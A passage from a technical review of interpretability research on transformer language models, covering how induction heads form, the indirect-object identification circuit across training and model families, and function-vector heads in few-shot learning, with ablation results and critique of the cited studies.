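where $\Theta$ means growth in proportion, up to constant factors. Doubling the length of a long list therefore makes the induction head take roughly four times as long to form.

This order arises because even an untrained attention head is somewhat useful. It spreads its attention evenly, so it returns an average of everything before it. That average includes the right label, so copying it is better than predicting nothing. The output layer can therefore start learning from it straight away, although the right label's share of the average shrinks as the list gets longer.

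The same averaging starts the matching. The first label is at position 2, so an even average over positions 1 and 2 gives the first item a weight of 1/2. That item's weight falls to 1/4 at the second label, in position 4, and to 1/6 at the third. Each item therefore leaves its strongest trace at its own label, even though no head has learned to look one position back. The second layer can begin to match on that trace. Once it does, training strongly favors sharper attention in the first layer, and $\alpha$ rises quickly.

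So in this model the induction head needs some information about the previous token to form, but not a finished previous-token head. This might also explain why clamping the attention pattern made so little difference in Singh and colleagues' experiment. Their sequences had only two pairs, so even an untrained head would have put a good share of its attention on the right item.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. The proof assumes that only the three quantities can change, that all the input vectors are at right angles, and that the question is always about the last pair. In ordinary text, knowing the previous token also helps predict common three-word sequences, which could make previous-token heads form earlier than the theory implies.

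*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) provides some evidence on the order in which these heads develop in real text. Xu tracked how varied each head's output was during the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model. Five induction heads passed a chosen threshold between steps 800 and 1,000. Nine previous-token heads passed it between steps 800 and 4,600, which means many of them developed after the induction heads were active. The checkpoints were about 200 steps apart, too far to show which kind of head came first. A head can also produce varied output before it settles on the position it will attend to.

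### Removing both kinds of head from language models

Xu also removed induction heads and previous-token heads from three trained language models. Two, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, are ordinary transformers. The third, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Each test sequence had 256 tokens, with a random pair A B somewhere in the middle and A again at the end. The model was right if it ranked B first as the next token.

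| Accuracy (per cent) | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4.05 | 1.00 | 4.80 |
| Without 3–4 induction heads | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Without 8–9 previous-token heads | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Without randomly chosen heads | 4.40 | 2.20 | 1.30 |

This is consistent with induction heads relying on previous-token heads, but the evidence is weaker than the zeros make it look. The intact OLMo model got only 20 of the 2,000 sequences right. In OLMoE, removing random heads did most of the damage that removing previous-token heads did. Xu also gives identical control figures for removing induction heads and removing previous-token heads, though there were more than twice as many previous-token heads and some were in different layers, so it is doubtful that the control is a fair match for the previous-token heads.

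Xu ran one of the random controls nine times in Pythia 1B, each time removing a different random set of heads, with as many from each layer as a broader search for induction heads had found there. Accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 36.05 per cent, compared with 4.05 per cent for the intact model. Xu could not explain why removing heads sometimes raised accuracy so much. Evidently the model can copy far more often than its normal score suggests, but something else in it usually prevents it from doing so. Accuracy on this test is therefore a poor measure of whether the induction circuit works.

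Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used a much more demanding test of the circuit, in which each prompt contains 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. The benefit of repetition is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In GPT-2 small, the two losses were 12.61 and 0.21 nats, a benefit of 12.40. When Wang replaced the output of the five strongest induction heads with their average, the losses became 12.51 and 7.65, which reduced the benefit by 61 per cent to 4.86.

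The effect varied widely between models. Wang also ablated a larger group of heads in each model, chosen by how strongly their weights connect them to one another, and random groups of the same size drawn from the remaining heads.

| Share of the benefit destroyed (per cent) | Five strongest induction heads | Connected group without those heads | Whole connected group | Random group of the same size |
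|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 63.5 |
| Pythia 160M | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 6.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 2.9 |

A value above 100 means the model did worse on the second block than on the first. The GPT-Neo row is of little use because random ablations were almost as harmful as removing the five induction heads. In Pythia 2.8B, the connected group contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so ablating it doesn't locate the circuit very precisely.

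GPT-2 medium still copied well without its five strongest induction heads. Its loss on the second block rose only from 0.20 to 0.62 nats. Induction heads may still be important there, because five heads are a smaller share of a larger model and weaker induction heads may already have been contributing much of the copying. Xu's results for Pythia 410M also suggest this. Removing three induction heads cut accuracy from 3.7 to 0.85 per cent, and it reached zero only after Xu had removed all 11 heads that passed the threshold. Alternatively, the remaining heads may have changed their behaviour to compensate. Wang's ablations don't distinguish between these explanations.

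In GPT-2 small, judging by the weights alone, head 11 in layer 4, a previous-token head, is better placed than any other head to supply the keys of all five induction heads. Yet ablating it destroyed only 1.9 per cent of the benefit. Ablating the 24 other heads in the connected group, leaving the induction heads intact, destroyed 13.5 per cent. Ablating all 25 heads together destroyed 72.9 per cent, far more than the sum of the two separate effects.

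This would be expected if the 24 heads include substitutes for the previous-token head, so that the model needs at least one source of the information but no particular one. Xu found a similar pattern in the 124-million-parameter model. Removing any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points from a baseline of 16.1, while removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered it by at most 1. A small effect from ablating a single previous-token head is therefore poor evidence that induction does not need such heads.

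MLPs contribute as well. Wang ranked individual neurons by how strongly their output connects to the induction heads. Ablating the top 100 removed less than 1 per cent of the benefit in GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M. Ablating the top 1,000, or 2.7 per cent of all neurons, removed 19.5 per cent in GPT-2 small and 37.1 per cent in Pythia 160M. Ablating random neurons removed 0.1 and 5.1 per cent, respectively. In Pythia 160M, ablating the top 1,000 also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats, so some of the effect there is probably general damage.

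Finally, Wang tried removing information that many of these heads might share. Wang used the weights, and in the Pythia models also activations, to pick two directions in the residual stream that carry much more information about position than about token identity, then deleted them at every layer. This removed 82 to 96 per cent of the benefit of repetition in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3 per cent. Induction should depend on position, since a previous-token head has to attend to the position just before its own. But the deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models and by more than 8 in the Pythia models, so only the GPT-2 results are much evidence about induction in particular.

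### When a token has had more than one successor

The basic circuit cannot choose between Oslo and Rome if the prompt contains both "Anna Oslo" and "Anna Rome", because both cities match the query equally well. If each has a matching score of 5 and there are 10 positions in all, each gets 49 per cent of the attention, so the induction head raises both logits by the same amount. To favour one city, the head must match on more than the previous token.

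In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They built sequences from a few chunks that contain the same tokens in different orders, such as *b c a* and *c b a*. The token after *c* is *a* in the first chunk and *b* in the second, so predicting it requires identifying the current chunk. In some sequences, they also arranged the chunks into larger repeating units.

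The models learned to predict these sequences from the prompt alone. Some of their induction heads, mostly in later layers, attended to the successor from the right kind of chunk, while induction heads in earlier layers attended to all past successors alike. The difference also appeared in ordinary language. One prompt mentioned San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then returned to the Alamo and ended in "San". An induction head in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while one in layer 2 attended about equally to both.

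Saanum and colleagues then set the output of every head they had identified as an induction head to zero. The two smaller models fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. It may have had another way of predicting the sequences, or Saanum and colleagues may have missed some induction heads. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Removing the induction heads had a larger effect than Wang found in GPT-2 medium and large, but the experiments aren't equivalent, because Wang removed only five. Neither experiment shows whether few-shot accuracy depends on the same heads.

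They also removed a single previous-token head, head 4 in layer 13, from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and looked at an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right kind of chunk.

Saanum and colleagues conclude that the head in layer 13 carries more than the identity of the previous token. They trained a linear classifier on the head's output, and it predicted with over 90 per cent accuracy whether the current chunk was of the same kind as the one before. Their conclusion is plausible because, by that layer, the residual stream at the previous position can already contain information about earlier tokens. In the sequence b c a, for example, a head in an earlier layer could write "b" at the position of c. A later head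 that looks one position back from a could then pass on both "c" and "b".

The result is also consistent with the redundancy in GPT-2 small. Other previous-token heads may have kept supplying the identity of the previous token, while fewer heads could supply the wider context. Removing all previous-token heads before layer 14 would help test this. If the induction head then stopped attending to successors altogether, it must have been relying on the other previous-token heads for the basic match.

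## The indirect-object circuit across training, size and model family

Induction heads can also contribute to a prediction without copying the token they attend to. The best-studied case is the circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Basic induction would predict "the", because "the" followed "to" earlier in the sentence, and a bigram model would probably do the same. To predict "Mary", a model has to pick out the name that appears only once.

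Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how GPT-2 small does it. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The logit difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

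### From a repeated name to an answer

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. They first found the heads that directly affected the logits, then the heads that affected those, and so on. They inserted activations from sentences with three different names, so that no name occurred twice. The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. In the table, 4.11 means head 11 in layer 4, counting from zero.

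| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | Copy the first "John" forward one position |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to "and" and write the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
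| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Mostly copy names once the name movers are gone |

As in the induction circuit, the previous-token heads allow the induction heads to attend from the second "John" to "and", the token after the first "John". The duplicate-token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first.

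An induction head would normally raise the logit of the token it attends to, in this case "and". In this circuit, later heads use its output to tell where the first "John" is. To check this, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads from sentences with altered position information. This reduced the logit difference at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. They did not establish how an induction head's output encodes a position.

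The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend from the final "to" to the second "John" and pick up this information through V-composition. Their output then changes the name movers' queries (Q-composition), so that the name movers attend less to "John". On average, the name movers put 59 per cent of their attention on "Mary". They copy whichever name they attend to, so their attention largely determines the answer.

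The S-inhibition heads pass on both the position of the first "John" and the name itself. By patching in correct and incorrect versions of each, Wang and colleagues could estimate how much each one matters:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t.$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the correct position and $-1$ for the position of "Mary", and $t$ is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and $-1$ for "Mary". With the wrong position and the right name, the formula gives a logit difference of $-1.32$. The measured difference was $-0.99$. Both are negative, meaning "John" gets a higher logit than "Mary", so position matters more than the name.

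### Heads that take over

Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, though it ought to have ruined the model's performance. When Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching after the removal, they found that other heads had started to affect the logits directly. Of the heads that weren't already in another class, they called the eight with the largest effects backup name-mover heads.

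These heads behave in different ways. Four act much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and another favours "John". Wang and colleagues chose an arbitrary cut-off for including a head.

The negative name movers also compensated by opposing "Mary" less after the removal, and one of them, 10.7, began to support it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses a later account by McDougall and colleagues, who call such heads copy-suppression heads. These heads lower the logit of a token that appeared earlier in the text if the model already predicts it strongly. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly at that point, so they have less to suppress. That would explain part of the compensation without any head having a special backup role.

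Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network at each step, which discourages reliance on any one part. They didn't test this. Training the same model without dropout would show whether backup heads still form.

### How well the circuit explains the model

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all attention heads outside the circuit and left the MLPs in place. This lowered the average logit difference from 3.56 in the full model to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of it.

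This test is fairly easy to pass. A smaller circuit with half as many heads and no backup or negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model. But it fails in a different way. Without its name movers, the smaller circuit can no longer do the task, while the full model still can. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model, and measured

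$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|.$$

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, this should be small for every $K$. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets where it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of them. So the model can do the task in ways that the 26 heads don't capture.

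The account did help predict an error. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. With a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent without it. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

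The largest gap is the role of the MLPs. The model still performed well after the removal of any one MLP after the first, but it could not do the task when all of them were removed. Wang and colleagues also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, where again only a few heads affected the logits directly, but not all of those heads attended to the two names.

### The circuit during Pythia's training

As Biderman and colleagues point out, most circuit analyses cover a single model, often at a single checkpoint. Tigges and colleagues followed the indirect-object circuit through Pythia's training on 300 billion tokens. They also studied three other tasks: completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and choosing a verb form that agrees with the subject.

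They measured behaviour in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. For each checkpoint, they used an automated method to estimate how much each connection affected the answer, then kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. Such methods are noisy, so small changes in which connections a circuit includes mean little.

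Pythia 70M never learned the indirect-object task. The larger models all reached about the same performance, and they learned the task after similar amounts of text. Among these, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as slowly as Pythia 160M.

In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training (about step 1,000). The models learned the task involving years immediately afterwards. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in indirect-object performance. Copy-suppression heads appeared over the same period, but at varying speeds.

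Tigges and colleagues didn't intervene on training, so this order doesn't show that the indirect-object circuit needed induction heads in order to form. The checkpoints are also about 2 billion tokens apart at this stage, too far apart to time the changes precisely.

Individual heads didn't always keep their roles. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. A successor head raises the probability of the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11". Late in training, the model's main successor head, 5.9, lost this function as head 11.0 took on more of it. Performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair, the kind of compensation seen with the backup heads, may be involved, but they leave the mechanism to future work.

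To find out whether the algorithm stayed the same, they measured how much of the effect at each step went through recognised kinds of head:

1. Name movers and copy-suppression heads, as a share of all heads' direct effect on the logits.
2. S-inhibition heads, as a share of all heads' effect on the name movers.
3. Induction and duplicate-token heads, as a share of all heads' effect on the S-inhibition heads.

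The first share was above 70 per cent and the others were generally above 50 per cent. Once the circuit had formed, none changed dramatically in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. So the circuit apparently kept working through the same steps when a head dropped out.

This is good evidence that the steps persist, though the measures are rather coarse. Tigges and colleagues reclassified the heads at each checkpoint, and for the third share a head only needed an above-average induction or duplicate-token score to qualify. The measures also might not show a change within a step, such as the S-inhibition heads coming to rely more on the name and less on its position.

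The algorithm also differed slightly between models. Pythia 160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger models do. In GPT-2 small, copy suppression works against the right answer, but in Pythia it helps, because the copy-suppression heads mainly suppress the repeated name, "John".

Tigges and colleagues found that larger models had larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and the number of components for the indirect-object task. In larger models, more heads shared each role, rather than each head becoming more specialised. The set of components in a circuit was also more stable in larger models, as measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 30 components with 20 in common would have a similarity of 20/40, or 0.5.

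All of these models come from one family with the same architecture and training data, so the similarities between sizes might be weaker in models that other groups trained on other text.

### Four tasks in three other models

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests this by comparing Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. OLMo and OLMoE were trained on the same type of data, and Pythia on a different type. All three models give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in at least 99.6 per cent of sentences.

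Xu selected heads by where they attend. A head counted as a candidate name mover if, at the end of the sentence, it attended more to "Mary" than to either "John". A candidate S-inhibition head had to give one "John" position at least 10 per cent of its attention, and at least twice as much as it gave "Mary". Xu took the top five of each kind. Previous-token heads had to attend at least 100 times as much to the relevant position as to others, and induction heads at least 50 times as much.

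Xu then mean-ablated each group and recorded how often the model still ranked the correct name first among all tokens. As a control, Xu removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, ten times for each of the two groups with a control row below.

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
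| Without induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Without five candidate name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random control for name movers | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| Without five candidate S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random control for S-inhibition heads | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. Intact accuracy was 90.4 per cent in Pythia, 87.8 in OLMo and 58.6 in OLMoE.

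The group of heads whose removal does the most damage differs by model: previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition candidates in OLMo and name-mover candidates in OLMoE. The comparison with ten random controls omits the previous-token heads, even though removing them had the largest effect. It also weakened the result for the S-inhibition candidates in OLMo. With a single random control, removing these heads had looked infinitely more specific than removing random heads, because the control had slightly improved accuracy. With ten controls, the effect was 4.8 times the average effect of removing random heads.

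Xu repeated the procedure on three more tasks: completing a later year, continuing a series such as the days of the week, and variable binding. In variable binding, the model reads where two people live and must name one person's city. For each task, Xu also selected heads that attended to a position relevant to the task, such as the first year in the sentence. The table gives the group of heads with the largest reported loss, and the change in accuracy when Xu removed it.

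| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | Name-mover, −18 |
| Later year | Task-specific, −69 | Task-specific, −1 | Previous-token, −6 |
| Series | Task-specific, −38 | Task-specific, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Variable binding | Task-specific, −16 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

Xu concludes that the method transfers between models but the circuit it identifies doesn't. Xu also says that no two of the 12 combinations share the same main group at a comparable effect size. The last row seems to contradict this, since previous-token heads are the main group in both OLMo and OLMoE, with similar effects.

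Some of the other entries are weak evidence too. In OLMo, all five series heads were in the first layer, where removing five random heads caused an average loss of 57.5 points. In Pythia, removing the original five heads for variable binding raised accuracy by 37 points. Four of them mainly attended to the first token of the text, as many heads do whatever the task. The loss of 16 points appeared only after Xu excluded such heads, and the same exclusion in OLMo discarded the heads that mattered.

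Xu hypothesizes that mixture-of-experts models build such computations on previous-token heads. The evidence comes from three tasks in one model, which is too little to establish the claim.

Xu also reports that GPT-2 small cannot do the indirect-object task, giving the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in only 57 per cent of sentences. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3 per cent on very similar sentences, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent. Xu doesn't use GPT-2 small in the comparisons, but the discrepancy is a reason to replicate the results.

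### Do the two studies disagree?

The two studies mostly measure different things. Tigges and colleagues examined which kinds of head carry the effect at each step, while Xu examined how much accuracy a model loses without a few heads of one kind. A model can score high on the first measure and still lose little accuracy on the second if other heads take over.

In GPT-2 small, the three name movers have the largest positive direct effect on the answer, yet removing all of them reduces the logit difference by 5 per cent. They would probably look unimportant under Xu's method, even though Wang and colleagues discovered them in this model. So the candidate name movers in Pythia 1B could still have the role that Tigges and colleagues describe, despite the small effect of removing them.

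Selecting heads by attention alone can also group together heads that do different things. A negative name mover attends to "Mary", as a name mover does. A head that attends to "John" might be an S-inhibition head, which changes where the name movers attend, or a copy-suppression head, which directly lowers the logit of "John". Xu describes the OLMo heads as lowering the subject's logit, which sounds more like copy suppression than S-inhibition in the original sense. Path patching could distinguish these possibilities.

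The two studies look more alike when measured by the logit difference, which Wang and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues both used. Removing the S-inhibition candidates from OLMoE didn't reduce accuracy, but it cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. In Pythia 1B, removing the name-mover and S-inhibition candidates together lowered it from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name now had the higher logit. Accuracy doesn't capture all of this change because it also depends on how the names compare with every other token. In OLMoE, the top prediction is a word that isn't a name in about 41 per cent of sentences.

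The results for previous-token heads are harder to reconcile, because Pythia 1B almost completely fails without them while OLMo does slightly better. Wang and colleagues' circuit allows for some variation, since duplicate-token heads can detect the repeated name without previous-token heads. But removing Pythia's induction heads lowered its score by only one point, so its previous-token heads must also matter in some way that doesn't involve induction heads. General damage to the model doesn't fully explain the failure either, because removing the previous-token heads left Pythia's accuracy on years unchanged.

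Tigges and colleagues measured the circuit only as far as the induction and duplicate-token heads, so their results don't show whether this dependence also varies within Pythia. They didn't study OLMo or OLMoE, so their finding that the algorithm is stable covers one model family, and Xu's results are a good reason not to assume that it extends to others.

### Fine-tuning the known circuit

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of texts. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect-object sentences for 1 to 100 passes through the data, then mapped the circuit again using the original method.

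The logit difference rose from about 3.6 to 11.56 after three passes and 26.83 after 100. The model already ranked the right name higher almost every time, so it mainly became more confident. The existing heads became stronger, including the negative name movers, even though those heads work against the task. Some other heads took on existing roles. For example, backup head 10.10 began to act as a name mover, and its direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

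Most of the gain came from heads that were already in the circuit. After three passes, the newly mapped circuit had a logit difference of 11.50, of which the added heads contributed about 2.2. After 100 passes, the added heads contributed only about 0.4 of 26.65, although the circuit had continued to grow.

Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on wrong answers. When the sentences ended in the subject's name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 within five passes. The name movers now raised "John" and lowered "Mary", the negative name movers did the reverse, and removing the S-inhibition heads no longer made a significant difference. When the sentences ended in a random name, the name movers lost their ability to copy "Mary". In both cases, most of the change was in heads already in the circuit.

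Further training on correct sentences restored the heads' original roles, including that of name mover 9.9. Chhabra and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a later year. The restored circuit matches the original more closely than circuits in different models match each other, because the same heads resumed the same roles. But this retraining started from the fine-tuned weights, which may still have contained much of the original circuit.

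A high score for a circuit after fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that the circuit is the same. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B on several tasks, including addition and subtraction, and identified circuits at successive checkpoints. The circuits preserved over 80 per cent of the model's performance on most tasks throughout, even as their components and connections changed. Chhabra and colleagues' test was more informative because they also ran the original circuit inside the fine-tuned model.

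## Function-vector heads and induction heads in few-shot prediction

Name movers and literal induction heads raise the probability of a token that is already in the prompt, but many few-shot tasks require an answer that isn't there. After "hot: cold, big: small, up:", the right answer is "down". The model has to infer from the examples that it should give the opposite, then do so for a new word. Researchers call such a task abstractive because the model has to generate the answer. In an extractive task, such as picking out the animal from a short list of words, the model can copy the answer from the prompt.

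### Extracting a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a few attention heads carry a representation of the task that still works in a different prompt. For each task $t$, they ran the model on many prompts with correct examples and averaged each head's output at the last token. This average, $\bar a^t$, keeps what the prompts have in common and mostly removes their individual details.

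They then shuffled the answers, so that the prompt might read "hot: small, big: cold, up:". It contains the same words in the same format, but the pairs no longer show the task. While the model ran on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, they replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured how far the probability of the right answer $y$ recovered:

$$\text{FV score}(a) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t,\,\tilde p}\Big[\,p(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^t) - p(y \mid \tilde p)\,\Big].$$

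For example, if restoring a head raises the probability of "down" from 5 to 12 per cent, its score on that prompt is 0.07. A head that only copies the example answers should score close to zero, because it can copy the same words from the shuffled prompt.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, Todd and colleagues took the set $\mathcal{A}$ of the ten highest-scoring heads and added up their average outputs. The sum is the function vector for the task:

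$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^t.$$

To test the vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. For comparison, they also added the average of the whole residual stream at that layer.

| Accuracy of GPT-J over six tasks (per cent) | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 39.1 | 5.5 |
| Average residual stream added | 79.5 | 9.5 |
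| Function vector added | 90.8 | 57.5 |

These figures include only queries that the model answered correctly with ten proper examples, so accuracy on all queries would be lower. They measure how much of the model's few-shot ability the vector restores.

The results without examples are more impressive because those prompts contain no answers to copy. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When a sentence began by asking what a word means, adding the antonym vector raised the share of continuations containing the word's opposite from 1.5 to 55.2 per cent. Adding a function vector in a late layer has much less effect, which suggests that the vector specifies the task and later layers carry it out.

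### How far the two kinds of head overlap

At the last colon in "hot: cold, big: small, up:", an induction head would attend to "cold" and "small", because they followed the earlier colons. Todd and colleagues found that their ten heads also mostly attended to the example answers. But some of them did not attend this way on other text with repeated tokens, so those heads were not simply induction heads.

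Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector (FV) heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head a prefix-matching score, which they call the induction score, and an FV score. They classed the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2 per cent by FV score as FV heads.

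In seven of the models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, the overlap was between 5 and 15 per cent. Some of the zeros mean little, because the groups are tiny in small models. Pythia 70M has 48 heads, so its top 2 per cent is a single head. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads and about 20 in each group. Two random groups of 20 would share 0.4 heads on average, so even one shared head would be more than expected by chance.

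The two scores are correlated. In most of the models, the FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high for FV score. Most heads score low on both, so the absolute scores may still be modest. One likely reason for the correlation is that both kinds of head need to find the tokens that followed earlier, similar tokens. Another is that many FV heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training.

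### Ablation with exclusion

Because of this correlation, a simple ablation is hard to interpret. If removing induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy, the drop might come from a few of those heads that also carry information about the task. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any in the top 2 per cent by FV score and took the next ones on the list. When they removed FV heads, they skipped any in the top 2 per cent by induction score.

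They mean-ablated between 1 and 20 per cent of each model's heads, and ablated random heads as a control. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt and 100 prompts per task. They had computed the FV scores on 26 other tasks, so they could not have picked a head for its effect on the test tasks.

When Yin and Steinhardt did not exclude heads that ranked as both types, removing either function-vector heads or induction heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads hurt it most. The gap between the two types was larger in larger models. As the researchers removed more heads, the effects of the two ablations became more similar, but the two sets of heads also overlapped more.

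With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters now lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, while removing FV heads still lowered it a lot. Removing induction heads and removing FV heads had similar effects only in the smallest model, Pythia 70M.

The token-loss difference gave nearly the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing FV heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, neither ablation had much more effect than removing random heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) found the same contrast between the two measures in three 3-billion-parameter models, two of which reuse layers.

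Differences between ordinary text and few-shot prompts help explain the split. By the 500th token of an ordinary text, there are many more names and phrases to repeat than at the 50th, so copying reduces the loss more. Ordinary text rarely contains lists of worked examples, so a head could be essential for few-shot tasks but hardly affect the average loss. Olsson and colleagues' evidence for induction heads is based on the token-loss difference, so it doesn't necessarily apply to few-shot accuracy.

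Exclusion only partly separates the two mechanisms. It protects only the top 2 per cent, so when Yin and Steinhardt removed 20 per cent of the heads, the two sets could still share many heads. It also leaves in place the heads that rank highly on both scores, so it can't show which of their two functions the model was using. The comparison somewhat favours FV heads, because their score measures an effect on few-shot answers, which is close to what the ablation measures, while the induction score only measures attention on random tokens. The result is still good evidence that larger models can do without most literal induction heads on these tasks as long as they keep their best FV heads.

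FV heads also don't all help. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied three Pythia models on tasks where the examples follow a hidden arithmetic rule. Some of the heads that responded to the example labels supported the right answer, while others opposed it. Removing the opposing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In Pythia 410M on one of the tasks, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 0.25 nats, removing the opposing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it about the same. Ablating a whole group can therefore have little effect because large effects within it cancel out. Wang chose the candidate heads by a different method from Yin and Steinhardt's, and the models were not very good at the tasks. On the task above, the intact Pythia 410M was right 54.6 per cent of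 the time, when guessing would give about 50.

### Large few-shot losses from removing induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt's result seems to contradict *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024). Crosbie and Shutova ablated the 1 per cent of heads (about ten) with the highest prefix-matching scores in Llama-3-8B. In three of their tasks, the model saw labelled examples and then had to label a new string of letters "Foo" if it followed a pattern and "Bar" if it didn't. In four others, the labels stood for kinds of word pair, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Without examples, the model was right about half the time on the tasks with two labels.

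| Accuracy with ten examples (per cent) | Intact | Without induction heads | With induction attention blocked | Without random heads |
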